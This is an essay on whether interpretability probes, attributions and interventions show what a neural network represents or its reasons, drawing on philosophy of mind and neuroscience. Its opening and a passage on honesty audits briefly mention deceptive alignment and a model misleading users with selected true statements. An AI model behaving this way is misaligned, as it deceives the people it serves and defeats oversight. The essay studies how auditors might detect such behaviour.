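# Whether interpretability probes and attributions reveal what a model represents

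## What do interpretability methods measure, and what are they asked to show?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does some task well. Engineers choose the task, the data and the procedure, but not the individual weights. There are often billions of weights, and they come with no description of what they do. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained network has learned and why it produces its outputs. Part of the motive is safety. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that safety measures based on outward behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while it pursues other goals.

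Interpretability researchers often make claims about what goes on in a model, such as that a language model represents the mood of a text or that a screening program rejected an applicant because of a postcode. They base these claims on numbers they have measured. How far the numbers support a claim depends on how the researchers obtained them and on what "represents" and "because" mean.

### Activations, layers and directions

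A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations vary with the input.

An invented classifier sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The last layer before its output has three units, so each review produces three activations. Together, these form the layer's activation vector, a point in three-dimensional space. The first unit responds to praise, the second to complaint, and the third to slang more common among writers under 35. The classifier multiplies the three activations by the weights 1, −1 and 0, respectively, and adds the results to get a score. It labels the review favourable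 if the score is above zero.

| Review | Writer | Activation vector | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | under 35 | (3, 1, 2) | 2 |
| Favourable | 35 or over | (6, 4, 0) | 2 |
| Unfavourable | under 35 | (4, 6, 2) | −2 |
| Unfavourable | 35 or over | (1, 3, 0) | −2 |

No cut-off on the first activation sorts these reviews correctly, because an unfavourable review (4) lies between the two favourable ones (3 and 6). No cut-off on the second activation works either, but a cut-off on the difference between the two does. Geometrically, favourable and unfavourable reviews are separated along a direction, a line through the space of activation vectors along which a property may vary. To find a vector's position along the direction (1, −1, 0), one multiplies matching entries and adds the products. For the first review, this gives 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + 2 × 0 = 2. (Strictly, one also divides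 by the direction's length, which only changes the scale.) The writer's age group varies along (0, 0, 1), which is at right angles to (1, −1, 0). Layers in working language models have hundreds or thousands of units and produce a separate vector for each word or word fragment, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Four families of method

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. The researcher gathers inputs labeled for that property, records the activation vector for each, fits the probe on some of these pairs and tests it on the rest. The result is usually the probe's accuracy on the test pairs. A common choice is logistic regression, which computes the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b))), where a is the activation vector and w and b are the probe's own weights. With w = (0, 0, 4) and b = −4, such a probe gives a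 probability of 0.98 that the writer is under 35 when the third activation is 2, and 0.02 when it is 0, so it classifies all four reviews correctly. The property can be unrelated to the network's own task. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of probing a sentiment classifier for parts of speech.

Feature attribution divides a single output among the parts of the input. The researcher supplies the network, one input and the output to be explained, and the method returns a score for each word of a text or each pixel of an image. One method deletes each word in turn and records how much the output changes. Another takes the derivative of the output with respect to each part of the input. If the first review in the table were "lowkey wonderful cast, dull ending", an attribution might give "wonderful" +3, "dull" −1 and "lowkey" 0, which add up to the output of 2. According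 to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024), "interpretation" in deep learning most often meant methods of this kind before large pretrained models arrived.

In activation analysis, a researcher runs a large collection of texts or images through the network, ranks them by how strongly they activate a given unit, and names the unit after what the top-ranked inputs have in common. A property may vary along a direction that no single unit matches, so many researchers first train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry has its own direction, called a learned feature. For instance, the vector (3, 1, 2) equals 1 × (3, 1, 0) plus 2 × (0, 0, 1), so a dictionary containing those two entries can rebuild it with all other entries at zero. A person or a language model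 then names each entry from the inputs that activate it most. Davies and Khakzar describe dictionaries of up to 34 million entries for one large language model. One entry was strongly active for discussions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and for pictures of it.

An intervention changes an activation during a run and measures the difference between the outputs with and without the change. The new value can be zero, the unit's average over many inputs, or its value on another input, which is called activation patching. On the first review, changing the classifier's first activation from 3 to 0 moves the score from 2 to −1, while changing the third from 2 to 0 leaves the score at 2.

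Researchers often combine these methods. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2, an early language model, short film reviews built from a template with either warm or hostile words. They used five techniques, including a logistic probe, to look for a direction in the model's activations that separates the two kinds of review. In the first layer, the cosine similarity between the five directions (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, compared with 0.02 or less with a random direction. The team then removed the sentiment direction from a model's activations while the model classified phrases from real film reviews, and the model lost 76 per cent of its above-chance accuracy. (A model with 90 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, would fall to about 60.) The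 similarity is evidence that the techniques found much the same direction, and the loss of accuracy is evidence that the model uses that direction to classify sentiment.

### Encoded, used, represented, reason

The weakest claim a researcher can make about a property is that it is encoded, meaning that some decoder can recover it from the activations. In the invented classifier, the probe's perfect accuracy shows that the writer's age group is encoded.

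A property is used if it is encoded and also affects the model's output in ordinary operation. Age group is not used, because the classifier multiplies the third activation by zero, so that activation cannot affect the score. Belinkov notes that early probing work largely assumed that encoded properties were used, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists distinguishing causal features from merely correlated ones as an open question.

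Real networks can encode information that doesn't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with the task, because it never varied. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and it did hardly better on networks trained on pairs without this restriction. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text, since the probe's accuracy was only 60 to 63 per cent when networks started from random word vectors.

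*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, uses the grammatical properties that linear probes can recover from it. The team removed all the directions from which probes could recover a property from the activations that feed BERT's word prediction, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Removing fine-grained parts of speech, which a probe recovered with about 90 per cent accuracy, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94 per cent to 12, while removing equally many random directions cut it to 56. Removing the starts of phrases, which a probe recovered with 85 per cent accuracy, left word-prediction accuracy at 94 per cent. The loss from removing phrase starts was still under one percentage point when the team hid the target words from BERT, as its training does. Elazar and colleagues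 suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. A claim that a model uses a property therefore has to specify the layer and the task.

The claim that a model represents a property is stronger still. Machine-learning researchers often call any activation vector a representation, and in that thin sense (3, 1, 2) automatically represents its review. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding draws three conditions for a richer sense from the philosophy of cognitive science: the activations bear information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. She imagines a version of BERT that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it misjudges "waltzes" to be a verb, an explanation that makes sense only if activations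 can be wrong about a word.

In the film-review classifier, age group meets the condition on information but not those on use or misrepresentation. If a sixty-year-old writes in slang, the third activation comes out at 2 and the probe predicts a writer under 35. Only the probe is wrong about the writer, because the classifier would give the review the same score whatever the writer's age. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) sets out the evidence needed for each of Harding's conditions: a successful probe for information, worse performance after removal for use, and better performance after a researcher corrects the activations for misrepresentation. Theories of content try to settle the further question of whether an activation that the model uses is about age or only about slang.

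Finally, a researcher may claim that a property was the model's reason. A motivating reason is a consideration in light of which an agent acted, and many causes are not reasons of this kind. A critic who slept badly may give a film two stars partly because of tiredness, without considering tiredness a reason to mark the film down. Age group cannot have been the classifier's reason for any verdict, because it did not help produce one.

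Use alone would not have been enough either. If the weight on the third activation were −2 instead of 0, slang would lower the first review's score from 2 to −2. Slang would then help cause an unfavourable verdict, but it would still be far from obvious that a program that adds up three numbers takes anything into consideration. Content doesn't settle the matter either, because the same content can go with different attitudes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts believing that the house is on fire with intending to bring it about. According to the inobservability thesis, neural measurements show a representation or a reason only together with an interpretation.

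### Why an auditor needs the difference

Suppose a streaming service uses the original film-review classifier, which gives slang a weight of zero, to choose which reviews to display. It hires an auditor to find out whether the classifier marks down younger writers, and she learns that a probe recovers age group from the activations with perfect accuracy. If she takes this as proof that the classifier uses age group, she will report a bias that the probe has not shown, and the service will delete the third unit without changing any scores.

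The same mistake can leave a real fault in place. Suppose the first unit, which responds to praise, misses praise in slang, so that "sick" and "fire" add nothing to a score. Younger writers then do get worse verdicts because of that unit. Deleting the third unit doesn't help them, but the people running the service now believe they have fixed the problem.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis. They balanced the two sentiments across Black and white writers, whose race was itself predicted from their language and location. A second classifier, trained on the network's internal vectors, identified the writer's race correctly in 64.5 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The abstract concludes that the decisions of text classifiers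 "likely condition on" demographic attributes. The second classifier's accuracy shows that the network encoded race. To establish that its decisions also used race, as "condition on" implies, one would have to alter the encoded information about race and check whether the sentiment predictions changed.

The opposite inference is sound in principle. As Elazar and Goldberg point out, if the vectors carry no information about race, no decision computed from them alone can depend on it. An auditor could therefore clear the model if she knew that every decoder fails, but one decoder's failure is weak evidence of that. When Elazar and Goldberg trained the network to defeat a particular classifier, that classifier's accuracy fell to 49 per cent, but a new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the resulting vectors, reached 56 per cent.

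Audits for honesty depend on the claim about reasons. Williams and colleagues describe the standard philosophical view that deceiving someone means intentionally causing a false belief. False statements also occur in jokes, fiction, role play and mistakes, and a speaker can deceive by omission without saying anything false. An auditor who finds that a model encodes a sentence's falsity, and treats that as an intention to mislead, could wrongly flag a model for writing a villain's lines and miss one that misleads its users with selected true statements.

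## Can a representation or a reason be observed, or only inferred?

A microelectrode records voltages in a neuron, and a few lines of code record the activations in an artificial network. Neither record specifies what the numbers represent or whether they amount to anyone's reason. The inobservability thesis starts from this gap, and the argument for it has four steps.

1. Measurements of a brain or a network give magnitudes, such as firing rates or activations. Interventions add causal relations between these magnitudes, the inputs and the outputs.
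2. The same magnitudes and causal relations fit more than one account of what the system represents, and more than one account of its reasons.
3. Choosing among these accounts takes assumptions about what makes a state represent one thing and not another, or what makes a consideration someone's reason. The measurements do not supply these assumptions.
4. Measurements therefore show a representation or a reason only together with an interpretation.

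This weak version of the thesis allows that a researcher with good assumptions can find out what a system represents by measuring it. The strong version holds that no evidence could ever settle which account is right. It requires the further premise that the rival accounts predict the same observations in every possible case and that nothing else counts for or against the assumptions behind them. One can accept all four steps and reject that premise.

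Rival interpretations of dopamine illustrate the difference. Voluntary action normally requires a small cluster of cells deep in the brain to release dopamine. *The Causal Map and Moral Psychology* (2015) lists three philosophical interpretations of this activity: episodes of pleasure, changes in how far a person's desires seem satisfied, and judgements about what it is best to do. Each is somewhat credible if one considers only the activity's effects on action. Its causes might favour one of them. If sweet tastes, massage and the restoration of blood sugar turned out to be by far the main triggers, that would be some evidence for pleasure. If the neural bases of judgements about what is good were triggers and those of sweet tastes were not, that would support the judgement interpretation. A researcher can use this evidence only if she already has a view about what usually causes pleasure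 and what usually causes judgements, as the weak version predicts. But it would still be evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the strong version.

### Observing a neuron at work

Philosophers of neuroscience have usually held that representations are theoretical posits, introduced to explain behaviour. Thomson and Piccinini (2018) reject this view in *Neural Representations Observed*, arguing that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations, which are therefore as real as neurons.

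On their account, a representation has content and stands in for something to guide behaviour towards it. They turn this into criteria that an experimenter can check. A sensory signal must carry information about a state outside the system, similar signals must map systematically onto similar outside states, and the system must use the signals to guide behaviour. A motor signal must correlate with a future state of the body or its surroundings, belong to the same kind of systematic mapping, and cause the movements that bring that state about.

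One example concerns single neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. A monkey fixes its gaze on a central mark while a light flashes briefly elsewhere on the screen. After a delay the mark disappears, and the monkey earns a reward by looking at where the light was. Many neurons keep firing through the delay, each for flashes in a particular region. In this version of the task, the flash and the coming eye movement always share a location, so the firing could represent either. Funahashi and colleagues separated the two by having monkeys look, on some trials, in the direction opposite to the flash. The firing of 59 per cent of the neurons then followed the flash, while 25 per cent were tuned to the movement. Damage to the prefrontal cortex impaired the monkeys' ability to look at remembered locations, but they could still look at a light that stayed on, which suggests that they use the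 stored signal.

Thomson and Piccinini add an argument that requires no recording. In it, S is the location of the flash, B is the state of the brain during the delay, and A is where the monkey eventually looks. If S affects A only through B, then by information theory I(S;B) ≥ I(S;A), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. If the light can appear in eight equally likely places and the monkey always looks at the right one, I(S;A) is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, so the brain must carry at least 3 bits about the location throughout the delay. This proves that the brain encodes the location, but not which neurons do so or whether their activity is about the location in any richer sense.

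Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, replies that no single sense of "observe" supports everything Thomson and Piccinini want it to support. Some philosophers count only unaided perception as observation, which excludes electrode recordings. Others also allow instruments whose output needs no further interpretation, such as a magnifying glass. Functional MRI doesn't meet this standard because it measures blood oxygenation, from which researchers infer neural activity, and its images come from averaging many scans and subtracting one task's results from another's.

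Single-neuron recording comes closer to observation because the electrode measures the cell's own voltage, so perhaps neuroscientists do observe neurons firing. But there is no reason to think that all firing represents something, and a researcher who decides that some of it does is applying criteria from a theory of representation. If "observe" covers whatever scientists infer from observations, then they have observed representations, but only in the sense that they have inferred them, as they infer the posits of any well-supported theory. As Drayson remarks, detecting rainfall from puddles is not the same as observing rain. In the debate about how people know one another's minds, Overgaard (2017), in *The Unobservability Thesis*, similarly finds it unclear what it means to call mental states unobservable.

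Thomson and Piccinini could answer that observing anything in a laboratory takes some theory. Physiologists needed Ohm's law to record the shape of a nerve impulse, and nobody concludes that nerve impulses are mere posits. But as they point out, Ohm's law had support that was independent of any dispute about nerve impulses. Their criteria for representation lack that independence because they come from teleosemantics, a family of theories on which content depends on what a state is for, and sceptics dispute whether neural states have contents at all. Drayson therefore seems right that "observed" is the wrong word. This doesn't weaken the experiment with the opposite eye movements as evidence.

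### Looking for maps in the brain

In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin (2024) looks for one important kind of representation, the structural representation, and argues that it has not been found. A structural representation stands for its target by resembling it, as a map resembles a terrain. Facchin adopts four conditions for it. First, the parts of the vehicle (the physical thing that does the representing) must correspond one-to-one to parts of the target, and the relations among the vehicle's parts must mirror those among the target's. Second, this similarity must guide action, so that a better match brings more success. Third, it must be able to guide action even when the target is not acting on the system, as a map of Tokyo helps a traveller still in Buenos Aires. Fourth, the system must be able to detect errors.

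A single neuron's response doesn't represent a bar part by part, because there is no privileged way to divide the response into parts. No neuroscientist claims that the first spike in a burst stands for the left end of the bar and the next spike for the part beside it.

Whole regions of cortex look more promising. Neighbouring neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, and another part of the brain maps the body's surface in a similar way. Facchin doubts that the layout guides anything. Hartmann and colleagues fitted rats with caps of infrared sensors wired to the region that maps the body. In some rats the wiring matched the region's layout, with the front sensor connected to the part for the head, and in others it was scrambled. Rats with scrambled wiring took longer to learn to discriminate infrared lights, but eventually did as well as the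 others.

Thomson and Piccinini cite the same study for the opposite purpose. They report that scrambling the connections after an animal has learned to use the device leaves it disoriented, and they take this as a sign that the mapping guides behaviour. The two findings are compatible. What seems to matter to the rat is that each sensor goes on feeding the same neurons, wherever in the cortex these happen to lie. If so, the spatial layout is not working as a map, but there is still a systematic mapping in Thomson and Piccinini's looser sense. (Facchin acknowledges that the experiment is not a clean test of layout, because rewiring also changes which sensor drives which neuron.)

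The requirement of one-to-one correspondence is also hard to meet. Neurons in the visual area MT respond to an object's direction of motion, but also to its speed, size and position. Cells in the rat's hippocampus that respond to places also respond to odours. Defenders of neural maps reply that a map can be partial or distorted and still work, as maps of underground railways do. Facchin accepts this for local failures, such as a map that shows Rome and Paris as one dot but gets most other cities right. But neurons that respond to only one thing are rare, if there are any, so the failures in neural maps are not local.

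Facchin's conditions were not meant to apply to detectors, which signal that something is present without resembling it, and neuroscientists usually describe single neurons as detectors. The argument also doesn't support the strong version of the inobservability thesis, because Facchin treats recordings as evidence against a precisely defined kind of representation. It does give the weak version some support, because a representation is a relation between a neural state and its target, and someone who looks only at neurons sees at most one side of that relation.

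### Manipulating what one cannot see

Scientists also gain confidence in things they cannot see by using them. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the example of electrons, which experimenters had sprayed onto a supercooled ball of niobium to change its charge. He concluded that "if you can spray them, they are real". This position, known as entity realism, does not require believing any particular theory of electrons.

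*Entity Realism About Mental Representations* (Nanay 2019) applies the test to the mind with two criteria. Changes in a mental state must directly influence observable behaviour, and there must be no straightforward way to explain the change in behaviour by non-representational processing of the sensory input. Snow buttercups turn with the sun, but they fail the second criterion because a well-understood mechanism explains the movement without a representation of the sun's position.

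Nanay's main evidence comes from how people shape a hand to pick something up. McIntosh and Lashley used matchboxes from two British brands, Swan Vestas and Scottish Bluebell, of which the Swan Vestas box is 25 per cent larger. They made a Bluebell box the size of a Swan Vestas box, and a Swan Vestas box the size of a Bluebell box. People opened their hands less for the enlarged Bluebell than for a real Swan Vestas, and more for the reduced Swan Vestas than for a real Bluebell. Their grip depended on what they remembered about the brand as well as on what they saw.

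Nanay concedes that a determined opponent might call this a learned response to the colours on the box, so he offers a case that is harder to explain that way. You look at a cup and close your eyes, and a friend tells you she has moved it ten centimetres to the left. You can still pick it up fairly well. To do so, you have to combine your sense of where the cup was relative to your body with what your friend said, and Nanay sees no way to explain that without representations.

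Drayson objects that the experimenters manipulated matchboxes, not representations. Nanay infers a change in representation because it would explain the change in grip. The physicists in Hacking's example, by contrast, acted on the electrons themselves. Drayson finds a closer parallel in an experiment that Thomson and Piccinini cite, in which Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated clusters of neurons in area MT of monkeys. The monkeys then tended to respond as if they had seen movement in the direction to which those neurons respond most strongly.

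In that experiment, the researchers intervened in the monkey's brain by changing the firing of some neurons. Drayson borrows a distinction from the philosopher Matthias Egg between detectable properties, which instruments can measure, and auxiliary properties, which an entity has only according to a theoretical model. A firing rate is detectable, but the content "movement to the left" looks auxiliary. A sceptic can therefore agree that stimulating these cells changes what the monkey does and still deny that the cells represent anything.

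Nanay restricts his conclusion to the representations and imagery that guide movement, and warns against extending it to beliefs and desires. Even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't establish what those representations are about. He notes that theorists disagree about whether motor representations are about the object, the goal or the possible action, and he takes no side. An interpretability researcher who names what a direction in a language model stands for is claiming more than that the model has some representation.

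### Electrons are inferred too

The most natural objection to the inobservability thesis is that if inference from theory made a claim doubtful, much of physics would be doubtful too. Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend the comparison with physics in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016). They argue that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena, on a par with electrons and electromagnetic fields, and that this view fits the best scientific practice. They reject the behaviourist view that a preference is a redescription of someone's choices, as well as the proposal that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes instead of mental states.

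Drayson could accept most of this. She calls representations theoretical posits, which leaves open whether they exist. A scientific realist believes in whatever the best-supported theories posit, observable or not, so a realist's belief in representations depends on how well supported the theories that use them are.

The objection shows that "nobody can observe it" does not imply "nobody can know it", which removes one argument for the strong version. It doesn't affect the weak version, since physicists also need theory to infer a particle from a track in a detector. But the comparison is imperfect. Two theories that assign different charges to the electron predict different paths through a magnetic field, so an experiment can distinguish them. Rival claims about what something represents only sometimes make different predictions. For example, the hypotheses that a prefrontal neuron stores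 the flash and that it prepares the eye movement predicted different firing once the monkey had to look the other way.

Other rivals do not differ in this way. Suppose an electrode triggers the neuron's usual firing when there has been no flash. On one account the firing is a false signal of a flash, while on another it is an accurate signal that the neuron's inputs are active, which is all it ever signalled. Both accounts predict the same voltages and the same eye movement. They disagree about what would make the firing a mistake, and settling that requires a theory of what fixes content. The strong version is most plausible in cases like this, but even here it holds only if nothing could favour one account over the other, including the success of a theory of content in explaining many other cases.

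### Causes that are not reasons

The comparison with electrons helps less with reasons, because a complete list of an act's causes may still not show which of them, if any, the agent acted on. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to judge four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked to explain their choice, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people are largely unaware of the processes behind their choices.

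Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, argues that this treats two questions as one. The position of the stockings may explain why a woman came to think the right-hand pair was smoother, but the consideration she acted on was that the pair was smoother. That consideration was false, but she reported it correctly. Sandis points out that "the reason for the cow's death was BSE" makes sense, while "the cow's reason for dying was BSE" does not. The position of the stockings was a reason for the choice only in the first sense.

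The experiment is also compatible with the woman choosing a pair first and noticing its smoothness only when someone asked her to explain. Sandis claims only that such studies give no evidence that people are systematically wrong about their reasons, which seems fair. But whether her belief about smoothness helped produce her choice or came after it is a causal question, so evidence about causes can rule out a reason that someone gives.

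In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that advanced language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They reject low-level computational detail as the starting point and begin with observable behavior, such as answering a question. From there they infer mental states through plausible links, from answering to knowing and from knowing to believing. On this approach, a description of internal structure does not by itself reveal a model's reasons, so inferring them starts with the model's behavior.

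If that is right, one might conclude that internal evidence is irrelevant to a model's reasons. *The Causal Map and Moral Psychology* argues at length against the corresponding conclusion about people. It argues against Max Bennett and Peter Hacker, who hold that behaviour is the primary evidence for psychological claims and overrides conflicting neuroscientific evidence. It also argues against Donald Davidson, on whose view one type of neural event could be a belief on Monday and a desire on Tuesday, depending on what makes best sense of the person.

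In the paper's example, a man called Farhad thinks it best to raise his hand in a vote to go on strike, and raises it. One philosopher holds that the thought alone moved him. Another thinks he also needed a standing desire to do what is best. Suppose both agree that desires, unlike thoughts, dispose people to pleasure when they get what they want, and move people to act in the way hunger and thirst do. Now suppose a complete map of the neural causes of movement showed that a distinct state with exactly these features contributed to Farhad's act. The first philosopher could save her view by counting that state as part of the thought, but the thought would then have the features she had used to distinguish desires from thoughts. Her own account of thoughts and desires, combined with the neuroscience, forces her to give something up.

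A model's internal structure can thus rule out a reason that its behavior suggests. Suppose someone attached a chatbot to the film-review classifier, and the chatbot attributed a low score to the writer's slang. The weight of zero on the third activation would show that this explanation was false, however sensible it sounded.

Uwe Peters describes another way in which human reasons differ from causes on a diagram. In *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* (2022), he argues that people who give reasons for a decision often go on to regulate themselves, thinking and acting in ways that bear out what they said. Suppose an editor tells a contributor that she turned down a review because it gave away the ending. She has set herself a standard, so she is more likely to turn down the next such review, and the contributor can complain if she doesn't. Her explanation is informative partly because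 she will try to make it true. Peters argues that AI explanation systems lack this feature. If an attribution method gives "wonderful" a score of +3, nothing in the classifier changes to keep the score accurate for the next review. He uses this difference to answer the argument that people are as opaque as AI systems, so one should accept the same kind of simplified explanation from both.

*On the Nontechnical Limits of Brain Imaging* (2020) argues that asserting something is an act in which a speaker takes some responsibility for its truth, whereas a scan detects brain activity. Better scanners would still not provide the kind of information an assertion does. The contrast is somewhat less clear for language models, because a model that has written down a reason takes that text as input for its next words. This may keep its later answers consistent with that reason for the rest of a conversation.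 Finding out whether it does would take an experiment, because the model's own statement that it will be consistent is not enough evidence.

### What full access to the weights changes

*The Causal Map and Moral Psychology* acknowledges that there is not yet an exhaustive account of how neurons produce human movement. For an artificial network, the weights and the code that runs them are an exhaustive account of how it produces its output. Anyone who has them can compute every activation for any input, without interpreting blood flow or averaging over scans. They can also repeat a run exactly, or change one number while keeping everything upstream of it the same. This removes many of the obstacles that Drayson emphasizes in brain imaging.

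This matters in practice when rival accounts predict different measurements. The monkey experiments required trained animals and electrodes that reached only a small sample of cells. A researcher with a network's weights can run thousands of inputs designed to separate two candidate properties and record every unit's response.

Full access does not tell her how to divide the activations into meaningful parts. The film-review classifier computes its score as the first activation minus the second, which suggests that it represents praise and complaint. But the same two numbers can be described by their difference and their sum, which are 2 and 4 for the first review (activations 3 and 1) and 2 and 10 for the second (activations 6 and 4). On this description, the classifier represents how favourable a review is overall and how much opinion it contains, and its score is the first of these. Both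 descriptions contain the same information and give every review the same score. Researchers who look for directions cannot prefer the first description on the grounds that the network has a unit for each of its terms, because they have already given up the assumption that meaningful properties line up with units. This is a version of Facchin's question about the parts of a neural response, and it remains here even though everything has been measured.

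Full access to a model also doesn't settle what its parts represent. For example, "wonderful" might raise the first activation when the classifier reads a sarcastic review that begins "Oh, wonderful, another sequel". The activation is correct if it represents the presence of words of praise, but mistaken if it represents the writer's approval of the film. The activation, weights and score are the same either way. A behaviourist could accept every number in the classifier and still deny that the activation represents anything. Nanay quotes B. F. Skinner, who expected physiologists to find out everything that happens inside an organism and thought this would complete a science of behaviour without overturning it.

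Some of the evidence that might decide between the two contents lies outside the network, in its training history. The engineers may have trained it to match the writers' own star ratings, or to match labels from people told to count words of praise. The finished weights could be identical in both cases. Whether this history affects what the activation represents depends on what determines a representation's content.

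## What makes an activation pattern represent one thing and not another?

Words of praise and a writer's approval usually occur together, so the film-review classifier's first activation carries information about both. A theory of content is supposed to determine which of them, if either, the activation represents. On Harding's account, representation has three conditions. The activation must carry information about what it represents, the system must use the activation because of that information, and the activation must be capable of being wrong.

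An object can carry information that plays no part in how it is used. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. A driver who navigates by the map uses the information about the streets, while someone who soaks up spilled milk with it uses neither.

The possibility of error distinguishes representing cats from responding to whatever happens to be present. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, you glimpse crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. If your mental state represents cats, it is mistaken in this case. A theory that implies the state could never be mistaken has not explained how it represents cats.

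### A frog and a black dot

A frog snaps at small, dark things that move past it. In a pond these are usually flies, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet. The neural firing that triggers the snap might represent a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving thing.

Suppose that in one pond every small dark moving thing is a fly and every fly is edible. The firing then correlates equally well with all three properties, and recordings from that pond cannot distinguish them, however many are made. If a researcher then flicks 50 flies and 50 pellets past the frog, and it snaps at all of them, the firing accompanies a small dark moving thing every time but a fly only half the time. If a state represents whatever it correlates with best, this one represents small dark moving things, and the frog made no mistake about the pellets. The firing may correlate even better with the pattern of light on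 the retina, since a shadow could produce the same pattern. Choosing the best correlate tends to shift a state's content towards its nearest cause, which the state hardly ever misrepresents.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. If a state represents whatever causes it, the state you have on seeing the crumpled paper means "cat or crumpled paper", and no state can be wrong. The sparse autoencoder entry for the Golden Gate Bridge raises the same problem because other bridges can activate it too, as Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. The entry may represent the Golden Gate Bridge and be wrong when another bridge activates it, or it may represent a broader class of bridges and be right.

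Experiments can separate some properties that usually go together. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, describes a dispute about a brain region that responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. People are experts at telling faces apart, so the region might respond to faces or to anything the viewer is expert in. Gauthier and colleagues found that it was active when car experts looked at cars and bird-watchers looked at birds, which favours the expertise explanation. The frog experiment likewise shows what triggers the firing, but not whether firing at a pellet is a mistake.

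Comparing networks with one another doesn't settle this either. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models increasingly agree on which inputs are similar because they are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that such agreement does not solve the disjunction problem. Finding the same brain state in two frogs would not help us decide whether it represents flies any more than finding it in one. Some of the agreement may also be due to chance. Landau and Keren cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that many of the reported effects disappeared after correcting for chance similarity, which grows with model size.

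### Dretske and the job of indicating

Fred Dretske's theory begins with a strict notion of information. A state R indicates a condition C if, given suitable background conditions, the probability of C when R occurs is 1. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would no longer do so if squirrels in the neighbourhood started ringing doorbells too.

Nothing can indicate falsely in this sense, so Dretske appeals to function to explain misrepresentation. Roughly, a state represents C if the system recruited it to cause some movement because the state indicated C. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it fails to do so. Similarly, a state with the function of indicating flies can occur when there is no fly.

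Dretske raised a difficulty using ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets draw them towards magnetic north, and so down into low-oxygen sediment, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them draws them upward instead, and they die. Their magnets may then be misrepresenting where the safe sediment is, or correctly indicating the local magnetic field. The magnets indicate the sediment by indicating the field, so selection for one was also selection for the other.

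Dretske proposed that a creature's states have determinate content only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same condition. No fixed list of nearer causes would then match what the state had the function of indicating. Barry Loewer replied that the list is complete when the creature dies, because learning ends then. Dretske later dropped the requirement for content in general but kept it for content that explains behaviour.

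On Dretske's theory, the relevant evidence about a network would be whether the property was reliably present during training whenever the activation was high, and whether very different inputs lead to the same activation. The Golden Gate Bridge entry responds to text in several languages and to pictures, so no single string of letters or arrangement of pixels explains its activity. But Loewer's objection applies to a network once its weights stop changing, because the set of inputs that activate the entry is then fixed, even if it is too large to write down.

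### What the training was for

Teleological theories hold that what a state represents depends on functions, and most defenders of these theories explain functions by history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive. Hearts also thump, but they were not selected for thumping.

Ruth Millikan applies this idea to the consumer of a representation, the system that uses it. Snapping and digestion benefited the frog's ancestors only when they caught food, so on this approach the firing represents food and is mistaken when the pellet causes it. Karen Neander emphasises the system that produces the representation. The frog's visual cells did exactly what evolution selected them to do when the pellet went by, which suggests that they represent small dark moving things and made no error. Appealing to evolutionary history therefore allows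 for mistakes, but teleological theorists disagree about when one has occurred. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls this an indeterminacy problem because the theory permits several contents where science and common sense expect one.

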